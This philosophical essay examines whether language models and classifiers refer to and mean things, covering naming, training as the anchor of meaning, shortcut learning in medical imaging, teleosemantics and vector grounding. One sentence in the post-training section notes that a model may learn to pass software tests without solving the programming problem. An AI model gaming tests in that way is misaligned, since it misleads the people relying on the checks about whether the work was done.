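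Baggio and Murphy want to keep checking chatbots for errors. They note that if "Peano" in a chatbot's biography referred to nobody, we couldn't say which of the biography's statements were true. They therefore suggest that a chatbot's summary of physics papers can be about electrons, even though neither the chatbot nor its words refer to them. This brings them closer to their opponents than they admit. Mandelkern and Linzen's claim about reference concerns a model's words, not the model itself, and if a text can be false about electrons, it already has most of what they wanted to defend.

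### Libraries, photocopiers and new sentences

If models get their words from people, they may resemble libraries more than speakers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have already thought. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning in their text derives from text that people wrote, as a photocopy's meaning derives from the original.

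The problem is that models write new sentences. To explain how these could inherit their meaning, Lederman and Mahowald start with a simple program that picks single words at random from human text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, since it is a copy of a word that did. But if the program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because the words came together only by chance.

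A program could start with that sentence and replace the name with another chosen at random. It might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and possibly nobody has written it before, but it seems meaningful. The program has copied the name from one place and the rest of the sentence from another.

Lederman and Mahowald think a language model passes on a more general feature, which they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it by the conventions of English. A model trained on intelligible text mostly produces intelligible text, but would produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit the meanings of its words from earlier uses, and its unity from the intelligibility of the training text.

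Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns. Suppose people had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and had produced text with the same statistics. Training on that text would have given the model the same weights and outputs. They conclude that intelligibility plays no role in what the model does.

But their example changes what the sentences mean and keeps them all intelligible, so it doesn't test what would happen if the training text made no sense. It also closely resembles Twin Earth, where people with the same beliefs refer to different liquids because their words have different histories. An externalist would say that the model's words would have English* meanings in that world and have English meanings in ours.

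### A window called Tellit

Names that a model coins are a harder problem, because no earlier text used them for the same thing. One example is GPT-4's name "Marion Starlight", supposedly for Robespierre, but people could dispute whom that text described. Lederman and Mahowald think the problem is clearer when a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and then uses those names to describe it.

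Suppose a chatbot draws a small house out of slashes and dashes and writes "I'll call the round window above the door Tellit." It adds that Tellit is wider than the chimney. The user asks it to move Tellit to the left, and the chatbot redraws the house with the round window on the left. If it now wrote that Tellit was below the door, it would seem to say something false about the window.

The later links of Kripke's chain are easy to find here. The chatbot computes each new token from the conversation so far, so its later uses of "Tellit" go back to the sentence that introduced the name. The baptism is harder to explain, because the window didn't exist until the chatbot drew it, so nobody in the training text can have named it. And on the standard theory, a person who introduces a name must intend to use it for a particular thing.

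If the chatbot has no intentions, perhaps someone else's will do. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- **The people who rated replies in post-training.** Their preferences shape how a chatbot behaves, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that a model without this training could do the task well enough.
- **The developers.** The maker of a thermometer can intend in advance that every reading will stand for a temperature, including temperatures nobody has thought of. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* similarly uses design intentions to explain how a model's outputs can have meaning, although it denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same network, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. They find it odd that only the chatbot's text would be meaningful.
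- **The user who asked for the names.** But a program that generated prompts at random could produce the same request by chance, and the reply would seem just as meaningful.
- **The reader.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but they worry that it makes meaning too easy to come by. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and croaked only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it. The croak still wouldn't be an English word.

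The objection about the two teams is weaker than it looks. Dennett's coin detector also came to detect something different when it was moved to Panama, though nothing inside it changed, and many people find that natural.

The name could also get its reference from the sentence that introduced it. Apart from "Tellit", that sentence consists of ordinary English words, and if those words can inherit their meanings, they already specify the round window above the door. Someone who thinks naming requires intentions can answer that an actor who speaks such a line on stage doesn't name anything. That seems right, but the chatbot's user then asks about Tellit, intending to refer to the window. From then on the chatbot can borrow the name's reference from the user, so only its first few uses are in doubt. Lederman and Mahowald mention philosophers who have begun to develop theories of naming that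 don't require the usual intentions, and some of these theories let later use help determine what a word referred to earlier.

The example also counts against Grindrod's view that models only consume names and never act as producers, who deal directly with a name's bearer. The chatbot made the window and can check the characters in its drawing to tell the user something new about the window, which looks very much like what a producer does.

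Lederman and Mahowald argue that if models have beliefs, desires and intentions, the standard theory of naming explains "Tellit" without any changes. If models don't have them, philosophers must either revise that theory or deny that the name refers to anything. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat apparent cases of a model coining a name that refers to something as some evidence that models have these attitudes. They use an undemanding sense of "attitudes", on which a system has them if they explain its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious.

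This evidence is modest because it depends on the theory that naming requires an intention. Lederman and Mahowald are also somewhat sympathetic to a compromise, on which most of a model's text has inherited meaning but the names it coins have none. Nearly everything a chatbot writes would then still have meaning, but "Tellit" would have referred to nothing when the chatbot introduced it, even though the user understood at once which window to look at.

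## Training as the link between an output and a property

A chatbot can introduce a name like "Tellit" in a sentence of ordinary English. SmartCredit only produces a number and StopSignDetector only makes a light blink, so neither can introduce a term this way. Cappelen and Dever propose that such outputs get their meaning from training. On their view, "550" means that someone is a high credit risk, and it has this meaning because developers trained the network on cases labelled for high risk.

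Cappelen and Dever reach this view by adapting Kripke's idea that a name starts with a baptism. A baptism involves parents, a baby and usually a ceremony, but they think the only essential parts are that some event ties a symbol to a thing and that later uses of the symbol depend on that event. Kripke extended his own account to kinds such as gold, where the name is tied to samples rather than to a person.

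For SmartCredit, the samples are past borrowers. Whenever the network gave a good score to somebody labelled as high risk, the training algorithm adjusted the network's weights. Lucie's score comes from those adjusted weights, so it depends on the earlier cases much as Luke's use of "Peano" depends on earlier speakers. This dependence doesn't require the network to intend anything. It also explains why StopSignDetector's programmer can't make the blinking light mean that there is a giraffe, since giraffes played no part in the training.

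A bank can see which borrowers failed to repay, but not which ones were high risks, because some risky borrowers repay. If the training labels record only missed payments, we still have to explain why the network's output means a high risk of default and not default itself. The best answer is probably that the network outputs a probability, and a high probability of default is what people mean by high risk.

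### Mislabelled and invented borrowers

Cappelen and Dever point out several decisions their theory still requires. Suppose a clerk mislabels three reliable borrowers as high risk. The property that fits the labels perfectly is then "being a high risk or being one of these three people". Hardly anyone would accept that "550" means this, but Cappelen and Dever have to explain why it doesn't.

People learn words from faulty examples too. A father at a pond may point at a few geese while teaching his daughter the word "duck", and her word will still mean duck. One could say that a few errors don't matter as long as most of the examples share the right property, or that the three labels were wrong from the start because the labels were supposed to record high risk. To break ties between possible meanings, Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing the one on which the system would know the most.

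The network can't learn much from three random errors, so they are easy to dismiss. But if the clerk had labelled every self-employed borrower as high risk, the network would learn that pattern and apply it to new customers, even though most of the examples might still be correct.

Developers sometimes add made-up examples, such as invented borrowers, to their training data, which raises a different problem. If anchoring requires contact with real instances of high risk, these examples can't contribute to it. But children learn the word "kangaroo" from drawings of kangaroos that never existed, and this works because the illustrator knew what kangaroos look like. Kripke also allowed people to introduce a name with a description. His example was Neptune, which an astronomer could name, before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Invented borrowers could play a similar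 role if their inventor knew what risky borrowers are like. If nobody involved in the network's history knew anything about lending, it is hard to see how the output could be about credit.

### Two ways to penalise a wrong answer

Another decision concerns the rule that measures the network's errors during training. Suppose SmartCredit first computes a probability that each applicant is a high risk, and the bank's software converts this into a credit score. Two common rules for judging such probabilities are the Brier score, which came from weather forecasting, and log loss, the same kind of penalty that developers use in pre-training language models. For N cases, they are:

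Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [o × log f + (1 − o) × log(1 − f)]

Here f is the probability of high risk that the network gave in a case, and o is 1 if the person really was high risk and 0 otherwise. The symbol Σ means the sum over all cases. Lower totals are better under both rules.

If the network gives a probability of 0.01 that a person is a high risk, and the person is one, the Brier score is (0.01 − 1)², or 0.9801, and the log loss is −log 0.01. The table also shows the scores for a probability of 0.001.

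| Probability given to high risk | Brier score, one category | Brier score, both categories | Log loss, natural logarithm | Log loss, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 1.9602 | 4.605 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.998001 | 1.996002 | 6.908 | 3 |

Cappelen and Dever give Brier scores of 1.9602 and 1.996002. These are sums of the squared errors for "high risk" and "low risk", whereas the formula in their book counts only one category. They also use base-10 logarithms. Neither choice affects the comparison, because adding the second category doubles every Brier score and changing the base multiplies every log loss by the same number.

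Log loss penalises extreme mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. When the probability given to the true outcome falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier score rises by less than 2 per cent, but log loss rises by half. The Brier score for one category cannot exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit. Training with log loss therefore discourages confident errors much more strongly, even when they affect only a handful of people.

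Cappelen and Dever use bitcoin speculators to suggest that this difference could affect what the output means. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the training data contain 97 ordinary applicants and three bitcoin speculators, all three of them high risks. The network is too small to get everyone right, and training could produce either of two versions. Version A gives the correct category a probability of 0.8 for each ordinary applicant but only 0.001 for each speculator. Version B gives the correct category a probability of 0.7 for each ordinary applicant and 0.6 for each speculator.

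Over all 100 people, the Brier penalties total about 6.9 for version A and 9.2 for version B, so the Brier score favours A. The log losses, using natural logarithms, total about 42.4 for A and 36.1 for B, so log loss favours B. Developers who chose the Brier score would get a network that treats bitcoin speculators as safe, and those who chose log loss would get one that treats them as risky. If training determines meaning, perhaps the first network's output means "high risk and not a bitcoin speculator", while the second's just means "high risk".

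This result would be surprising, because engineers usually choose a scoring rule for technical reasons and don't think of it as deciding what the output is about. The effect also depends on the network's limits. Under both rules, a network minimizes its average penalty by giving each group a probability equal to the share of its members who are high risks. A network large enough to treat speculators separately would therefore produce much the same probabilities under either rule.

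It seems more natural to say that both networks' outputs mean high risk and that the first network is badly wrong about speculators. This relies on the labels, which were the same for both networks. If the meaning depended on which people the finished network picks out, the first network would have made no mistake about speculators.

### Why the score is about Lucie

"550" also has to be about somebody. Cappelen and Dever explain this using Gareth Evans's account of names, which Grindrod also used. Evans thought that a name usually refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it.

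Evans illustrated this with a story about a young man nicknamed Turnip who leaves his Scottish village. Some fifty years later, a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few old villagers who remember Turnip mistake the stranger for him. When they say "Turnip is coming for his coffee", they are still talking about the man who left, and what they say is false. But younger villagers pick up the name too, and everything they know about "Turnip" comes from watching the hermit. Evans thought that once the old villagers have died, the name can come to refer to the hermit.

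The bank's file on Lucie contains her income, debts and payment record. SmartCredit computes its score from this file, and most of the information in it comes from Lucie's life. On the adapted theory, this makes the score about her, although the network has no direct contact with her and may not even process her name. If one missed payment in the file belongs to another woman called Lucie, the score is still about the first Lucie, but it is partly based on an error. If the bank had loaded the other woman's entire record by mistake, the score would be about the other woman, whoever received the letter.

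This gives sensible results that match the complaints Lucie could make. In one case she can say that the bank is wrong about her, and in the other that the score isn't hers. Mixed files are harder. Evans didn't think the source of the most information was always dominant, and a single bankruptcy might affect a credit score more than years of paid bills. If the bankruptcy belongs to the other Lucie and everything else to the first, it is unclear whether to measure dominance by the number of entries or by their effect on the score.

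### Ink on moles and X-rays from two hospitals

So far, it has been easy to say which property the developers trained SmartCredit to detect. But real training data often contain several properties that occur together, and a network may rely on one that nobody had in mind. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a 2026 review, calls this shortcut learning. A model relies on a convenient cue that lacks the intended connection to the disease, and it fails when the cue disappears or changes.

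Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested whether such ink affected a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They used images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, taken with and without ink. The network misclassified 17 of the harmless moles as melanomas without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked images, the network misclassified only three. The researchers suggest that the network may have learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was common in the melanoma images used to train it.

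Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a less visible shortcut in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2 per cent of the images were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

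Zech and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new images from those two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital would have scored 0.861 on the first test. A network they trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified more than 99.9 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

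Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that tests whether the pneumonia network used the hospital, which the evidence so far doesn't show. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5 per cent, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network used the hospital as a substitute for the disease.

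Researchers have found similar shortcuts since then:

- **COVID-19.** In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Training on images from a single region didn't solve the problem.
- **Artery disease.** *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes a classifier trained on data in which the imaging device was correlated with patients' health. It performed well only when the test images preserved or strengthened that correlation. A classifier trained without the correlation performed steadily on all the tests.
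- **Tissue samples.** *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared general-purpose networks that turn images of tissue into vectors. In only one of them, Virchow2, did nearby vectors depend more on the type of cancer than on the medical centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) still found no model that was robust on every kind of sample, although models whose vectors depended more on biology lost less performance to shortcuts.

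### Wrong about the disease, or right about the ink?

When the skin network gives a high melanoma score to a harmless mole with ink around it, the output may be about melanoma, in which case it is false. Or it may be about ink, in which case it is true and the hospital has misunderstood it.

Researchers use both descriptions. Winkler and colleagues count the harmless moles as false positives, which assumes the output is about melanoma. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses a set of tissue images in which one hospital's samples look pink, another's look purple, and cancer is more common at one hospital. It concludes that a network trained on these images is "actually learning to distinguish between different lab equipment". This may only be a vivid description of the network's method, but taken literally it suggests the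 output is about equipment.

The claim that the skin network's output means "ink" is easy to reject, because the network correctly identified 22 of the 23 melanomas when there was no ink, and these would all be mistakes if the output were about ink. Someone could instead say that the output means "melanoma or ink", and then the 41 extra errors that appeared with the ink would count as correct. In the same way, one could call Dennett's coin detector a flawless detector of quarters and slugs. This problem can arise for any detector that makes mistakes, including a frog that snaps at any small dark thing that moves. If we could always widen the meaning to cover whatever triggers an output, no output could be false.

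A network's use of a stand-in also doesn't show that its output is about the stand-in. Radiologists detect pneumonia through pale patches on an image, but their word "pneumonia" doesn't mean pale patches. In an extreme example, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans (*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*). The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Knees don't reveal diet directly, and the researchers traced the results to other differences between the patients. Yet it seems natural to call the outputs poor predictions about beer and beans, since those were the labels.

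These are good reasons to say the outputs misreport the disease, but the labels can't always settle which property an output is linked to. If every melanoma in the training data has ink around it and no harmless mole does, the labels fit "melanoma" and "ink" equally well, and so does every correction the algorithm makes. Ostertag raised the same problem about water and the oxygen in it. His objection is much stronger here than against models that adopt words from people, because here the network's training is supposed to create the link.

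Cappelen and Dever could reply that doctors wrote "melanoma" because they had examined the tissue, and would have written it whether or not ink was present. This is a plausible way to choose between the two properties. It makes the output's meaning depend on the people who supplied the labels as well as on the training. It still differs from Alfred's theory, because the meaning depends on how the doctors sorted the cases, not on what a programmer privately wishes.

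Labels can be less clear than this. In the pneumonia study, software labeled the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays from radiologists' reports. Zech and colleagues note that the software for Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. So the network learned from labels that stood for slightly different things in different places, and "pneumonia" may only approximately describe what they had in common.

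The comparison with radiologists is also limited, because a radiologist knows much about pneumonia besides how it looks on an X-ray, such as that it is an infection and can kill. If she discovered that she had been relying on the metal token, she could say that her diagnoses had been bad. Because of her other knowledge, her word is still about pneumonia even when her method fails. The network has no such knowledge, because all it learned about pneumonia is how to turn an image into a score. If its output is still about pneumonia when it relies mostly on which hospital the image came from, this must be because of how people labelled the training cases or how they use the result.

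### Categories that change after training

A network can also keep learning after its developers have finished with it. Cappelen and Dever discuss a cancer detector that changes how it classifies lumps. Suppose doctors trained it on lumps they had labelled cancerous or harmless, and it continues to learn from what happens to the patients. It gradually stops classifying some slow-growing lumps as cancer and starts classifying as cancer some lumps that the doctors had considered harmless. The new classification better predicts which patients will become seriously ill. Either the detector is now making mistakes about cancer, or it has discovered something about cancer, or its output has come to mean something else.

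Cappelen and Dever compare the detector with a human researcher who redraws the boundary in the same way. Her colleagues might say she was wrong about cancer or had found out what cancer really is, but either way they would take her to be discussing the same disease as before. This fits Kripke's account, on which a word for a kind refers to whatever the original samples have in common. People can then be mistaken about which other things belong to the kind, and scientists can even discover that a few of the original samples don't. If the researcher can change her classifications without changing the subject, the detector's new classifications don't by themselves show that its output has a new meaning.

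But meanings sometimes change, as Evans's villagers show. Cappelen and Dever also describe a loan program that drifts from its original task. Suppose it keeps adjusting itself to the bank's profits. Customers who often pay late may be profitable because of late fees, so the program begins to give them better scores. At first, these scores seem wrong about the customers' risk. After ten years of such adjustments, the original borrowers may have almost no influence on the weights, just as the old villagers' memories of Turnip no longer affected how people used his name. It would then be reasonable to say that the score is about profit. There may be no exact date on which its meaning changed, as is true of many human words.

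The researcher's change of mind is easier to notice than the detector's drift, because she has to persuade her colleagues and can explain whether she is proposing a new definition or reporting a discovery about the old category. When a hospital's detector drifts, the screen still shows the word "malignant", and doctors may not find out that the word now appears for a different group of patients until they compare the results with biopsies.

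## Selection and function in brains and in training

A cancer detector that changes its classifications has gone wrong only if there is something it is supposed to do. Biologists also describe organs by what they are supposed to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Many philosophers explain this through history. Hearts still exist because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, while the noise made no difference. According to this selected-effects theory, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why things of its kind persist.

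Teleosemantics is the family of theories that explain content through functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of brain cells that fire when an edge comes into view. The firing carries information about edges, as smoke carries information about fire, and other parts of the brain use it to find food. This helped our ancestors survive, so signalling edges is the cells' function. In an illusion called Kanizsa's triangle, people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there because the cells fire when there is no edge. The firing can misrepresent, unlike smoke, because the cells have a function they can fail to perform.

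Philosophers in this tradition disagree about which part of a state's history determines its content. Karen Neander emphasises what the state evolved to respond to. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau focus on how the rest of the organism uses the state, and what must be true for the resulting action to succeed. Fred Dretske gives a large role to learning within a single life, in which a state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

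### The frog, the fly and the pellet

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves past. Usually this is a fly, but if somebody rolls a lead pellet past the frog, it snaps at that too. According to teleosemantics, the brain state behind the snap means "fly" rather than "fly or pellet", because it helped earlier frogs survive by making them catch flies. So on this view, the state misrepresents the pellet.

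But the same history fits other descriptions. The state might mean "food", since frogs benefited from the nourishment, not the species of insect. Or it might mean "small dark moving thing", since that is what the frog's eyes respond to, in which case the frog is right about the pellet but unlucky that it isn't food. Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't settle which description is correct. In a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly, frogs that snap at flies also snap at small dark moving things, so they have the same number of offspring under either description.

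Frogs survived because flies were nourishing, not because they were dark, which supports Millikan's kind of answer. Neander could reply with equal truth that the flies' size and darkness, rather than their nutritional value, made the frogs snap. Both facts help explain why frogs have the state, and the history alone doesn't show which one determines its content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen philosophers who have tried to solve the problem, and still counts it among the objections without a satisfactory answer.

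Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers worry too much about exactly what a state represents. They regard theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behaviour, which don't need to settle every question of this kind. This seems reasonable for the frog, because nothing it does depends on the difference between flies and food. It is less satisfactory for a patient whose skin scan comes back positive, because she needs to know whether the output is about melanoma or about the ink that surgeons put around it.

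### Whether gradient descent is selection

The usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't look much like natural selection. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ, and some of them leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent usually changes a single network, using this rule:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

Here L is the loss, the penalty for the network's errors on a batch of examples. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Suppose a network has just one weight, w, its loss is (w − 3)², and η is 0.1. If w starts at 1, the gradient is −4, so w becomes 1.4. Then the gradient is −3.2, and w becomes 1.72. The steps get smaller as w approaches 3, and the program never tries out a worse weight and rejects it.

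*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless counts training by gradient descent as selection, in which each small change builds on the last. It answers the objection that the changes aren't random by arguing that they aren't random in domestication either. But a breeder chooses among actual puppies, whereas gradient descent calculates the change directly. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead finds the variation in the network's random starting weights. A large network contains many patterns by chance, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens others. These patterns are more like a population, although they don't reproduce.

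The following table compares four ways in which something can acquire a function:

| Process | What varies | What remains | Why it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits across a population | Traits that spread through it | Their bearers left more offspring |
| Learning by trial and error | One animal's behaviour and the connections in its brain | Behaviour that paid off | Rewards strengthened it |
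| Gradient descent | One network's weights from step to step | Weights that reduce the loss | Later steps would change them if they increased it |
| Design | Plans and prototypes | The version the designer chooses | The designer expects it to serve a purpose |

For teleosemantics, the last column matters most. Suppose an early training step strengthens a connection that helps a network tell plurals from singulars. If the connection survives a million more steps because it keeps improving predictions, its effects explain why it is still there, just as pumping blood explains why hearts exist. Other connections may survive only because they do no harm, and these have no function.

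Not every version of the theory requires a population, either. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes three processes that, according to the philosopher Nicholas Shea, can set standards of success: natural selection, contributing to an individual's own persistence, and learning from feedback. Gradient descent fits the last of these fairly well.

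Training also involves design, because engineers choose the examples and the penalty. Even if an internal state's function comes from an engineer's purposes, its content need not depend on the engineer's interpretation. Shepherds bred sheepdogs for their own purposes too, and we don't conclude that a dog sees sheep only because a shepherd interprets its brain that way. The shepherds decided which dogs would breed, and the dogs' brains came to track sheep because that was how dogs met the shepherds' standard. An engineer similarly sets a network's task without choosing the internal states that will perform it.

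This leaves open when a network with random weights first begins to represent anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics was never meant to answer such questions. The theory explains what determines the content of states in a system already organised to use them, not how that organisation arises. The same question is open for evolution, since nobody can name the first animal whose brain represented something.

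### Five things that people call grounding

The "vector grounding problem" adapts the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's earlier problem about symbols. A language model turns text into vectors and vectors into more text, so it is puzzling how any of this could be about dogs or rain. People often say that the model lacks grounding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things they might mean. In the case of the word "dog", these are:

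- referential grounding, which connects the word, or an internal state, to actual dogs;
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to stored sights, sounds and movements, such as the look of a dog;
- relational grounding, which connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry";
- communicative grounding, in which two speakers make sure that they use the word in the same way;
- epistemic grounding, which connects it to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

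They argue that only referential grounding solves the vector grounding problem. The other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which doesn't explain how any representation comes to be about dogs. They allow a partial exception for logical words like "and", which don't stand for things. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

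In an earlier version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that training on sensory recordings would not by itself provide the missing connection. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect "football" with the feel of a kick and the sight of a pitch, but it would have no more direct contact with footballs than a language model has, because it too learns only from records that people left behind. They grant that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but they consider this a difference of degree.

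Their own account, as the published abstract sets it out, has two conditions. A system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying that information. The argument runs as follows:

1. People write about things they have dealt with or heard about, so text carries information about those things.
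2. Training on text therefore gives a model's internal states indirect connections to the same things.
3. Training keeps some internal states because the information they carry helps the model succeed.
4. In some cases, success depends on how the world is and not only on which words follow which.
5. The states that training keeps for this reason have the function of carrying information about the world, so they represent it.
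6. Outputs that these states help to produce are then about the world too, whoever reads them.

People rely on indirect connections too, as Luke did when he wrote about Peano. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a text-trained model, unlike a person, depends on such connections for everything. They also don't claim that the model understands what it represents, since brain cells can represent edges without understanding them.

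The claim that success depends on the world is the hardest to defend. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from the further functions it may serve by doing so. They defend the claim separately for post-training and pre-training.

### Post-training and the people who judge the answers

Suppose developers show judges pairs of replies, ask only which reply contains more truth, and then train the model on these choices using direct preference optimisation. If a state that carries information about Madrid's location helps the model produce the preferred replies, this training strengthens or preserves that state. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the state has the function of tracking where Madrid is. This function sets a standard for getting the location right, though the model can still get it wrong.

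Grindrod finds it odd that post-training, a relatively marginal procedure, should make the difference between having content and having none. Models already write impressive text before post-training, which is what made people ask whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate, since very simple animals have states with content. Feathers are a good parallel from biology. They may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly, and selection for flight could give them a new function without building them from scratch.

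A more serious difficulty is that the judges can be wrong. Suppose most judges believe that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. They will prefer replies that include this claim, and the training will favour whatever makes the model's replies match their beliefs. Where the judges are right, the true replies are also the ones that match their beliefs, so these cases raise the same problem as the frog.

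Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that judges who look things up prefer true replies because they are true, just as the doctors who examined tissue wrote "melanoma" because of the disease. This answer is convincing when the judges check carefully, but much less so when they go by how confident a reply sounds. Developers also train models on programming problems where software tests the answer. This standard doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though a model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem.

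Wojciech Kryszak objects to the whole approach in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of the paper for the Brains Blog. Engineers also tune simple industrial controllers to guide successful behaviour, Kryszak says, so what makes a language model different? A defender of teleosemantics can accept that a controller has a very simple state that is about, for example, the temperature of a furnace. Anyone who finds that absurd will want content to require more than information, use and a history of selection.

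### Whether pre-training selects only for predicting text

Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next token well. Grindrod concludes that pre-training gives the model no function concerning the world. He is following a 2021 paper by Patrick Butlin, who has since modified his view. Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would presumably learn to predict that language well, so a model can predict expressions successfully without their referring to anything.

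The general reasoning behind this objection gives the wrong result for brains. Natural selection favours only what helps organisms leave descendants, but it doesn't follow that a frog's brain represents only descendants. A state in the frog's brain helped frogs leave descendants by tracking flies. Similarly, a model might predict text partly by tracking what the text is about. Grindrod's artificial language has no subject matter to track, so it doesn't show what training on English selects for.

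One reason to expect such tracking, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, is that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model that memorised every sentence about a house fire would need a great deal of capacity, while one that represented the fire as the common cause of the smoke, the sirens and the insurance claim could predict many new sentences with much less. Reducing the prediction loss is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text more efficiently, so training should favour the method that needs less capacity where the network can find it.

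Their best evidence comes from the Othello model and its internal record of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the record marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. They also found that switching a square from "yours" to "mine" changes the model's predictions to match. The record seems to exist because it improves the predictions, and it is wrong if it doesn't match the position.

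But the list of moves completely determines the position on an Othello board, so the record tracks something that anyone could work out from the text. Sentences about Madrid don't determine what Madrid is like. If the training text consistently put Madrid on the coast, a model would reduce its loss by representing Madrid as a port. Pre-training corrects a frog-like detector only when the text conflicts with it, while a frog's detector is corrected by whether the frog catches flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to certain domains and say that games are a special case because their rules are fixed.

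Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider tasks that a user sets in a prompt. In one experiment, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed models the numerical codes that computers use for several colours and asked for the codes of others, and GPT-3 did well. The correct answer depends on the colour and not just on what text usually comes next, so Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the examples can give the model a standard of success without changing its weights. This stretches the idea of selection a long way, since nothing within a single run has persisted because of its past success.

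Adding a camera or a body to a language model doesn't automatically change what the model's states are for. In SayCan, a robot system, a language model breaks instructions into steps and separate software moves the robot. Nobody retrains the model when the robot drops a cup, so the robot's failures don't affect what the model's states are for. In newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, training connects what the robot sees with what it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training selects some states because they guide the robot to success.

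In their summary for the Brains Blog, they add that if models have content, it may be partly or fully alien. A network's training is very different from an animal's life, and the network may track features of the world that people have no word for. Its "pneumonia" state might then represent some other pattern in the images that helped with the task, rather than pneumonia or the hospital.

### Saying something of something

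Content of this sort still isn't a complete statement. Someone who writes "Lucie" and "high risk" on a piece of paper has mentioned a woman and a property without saying that the woman has the property. To say that she has it is to predicate the property of her. Cappelen and Dever think that a causal chain might explain names but can't explain predication, because predication isn't an object that a chain could lead back to, so they turn to function to explain it.

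They start from the work of Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, who take predication to be something that thinkers do. For Hanks, predicating is sorting, so to predicate green of a leaf is to group it with the green things, whether by hand, in speech or in thought. His example is a sniffer wasp, which people train to find landmines by giving it the explosive TNT laced with sugar. When the wasp flies to something that smells of TNT, it sorts that thing with others that have the smell, and so predicates the smell of it. If it flies to something without the smell, it has made a mistake.

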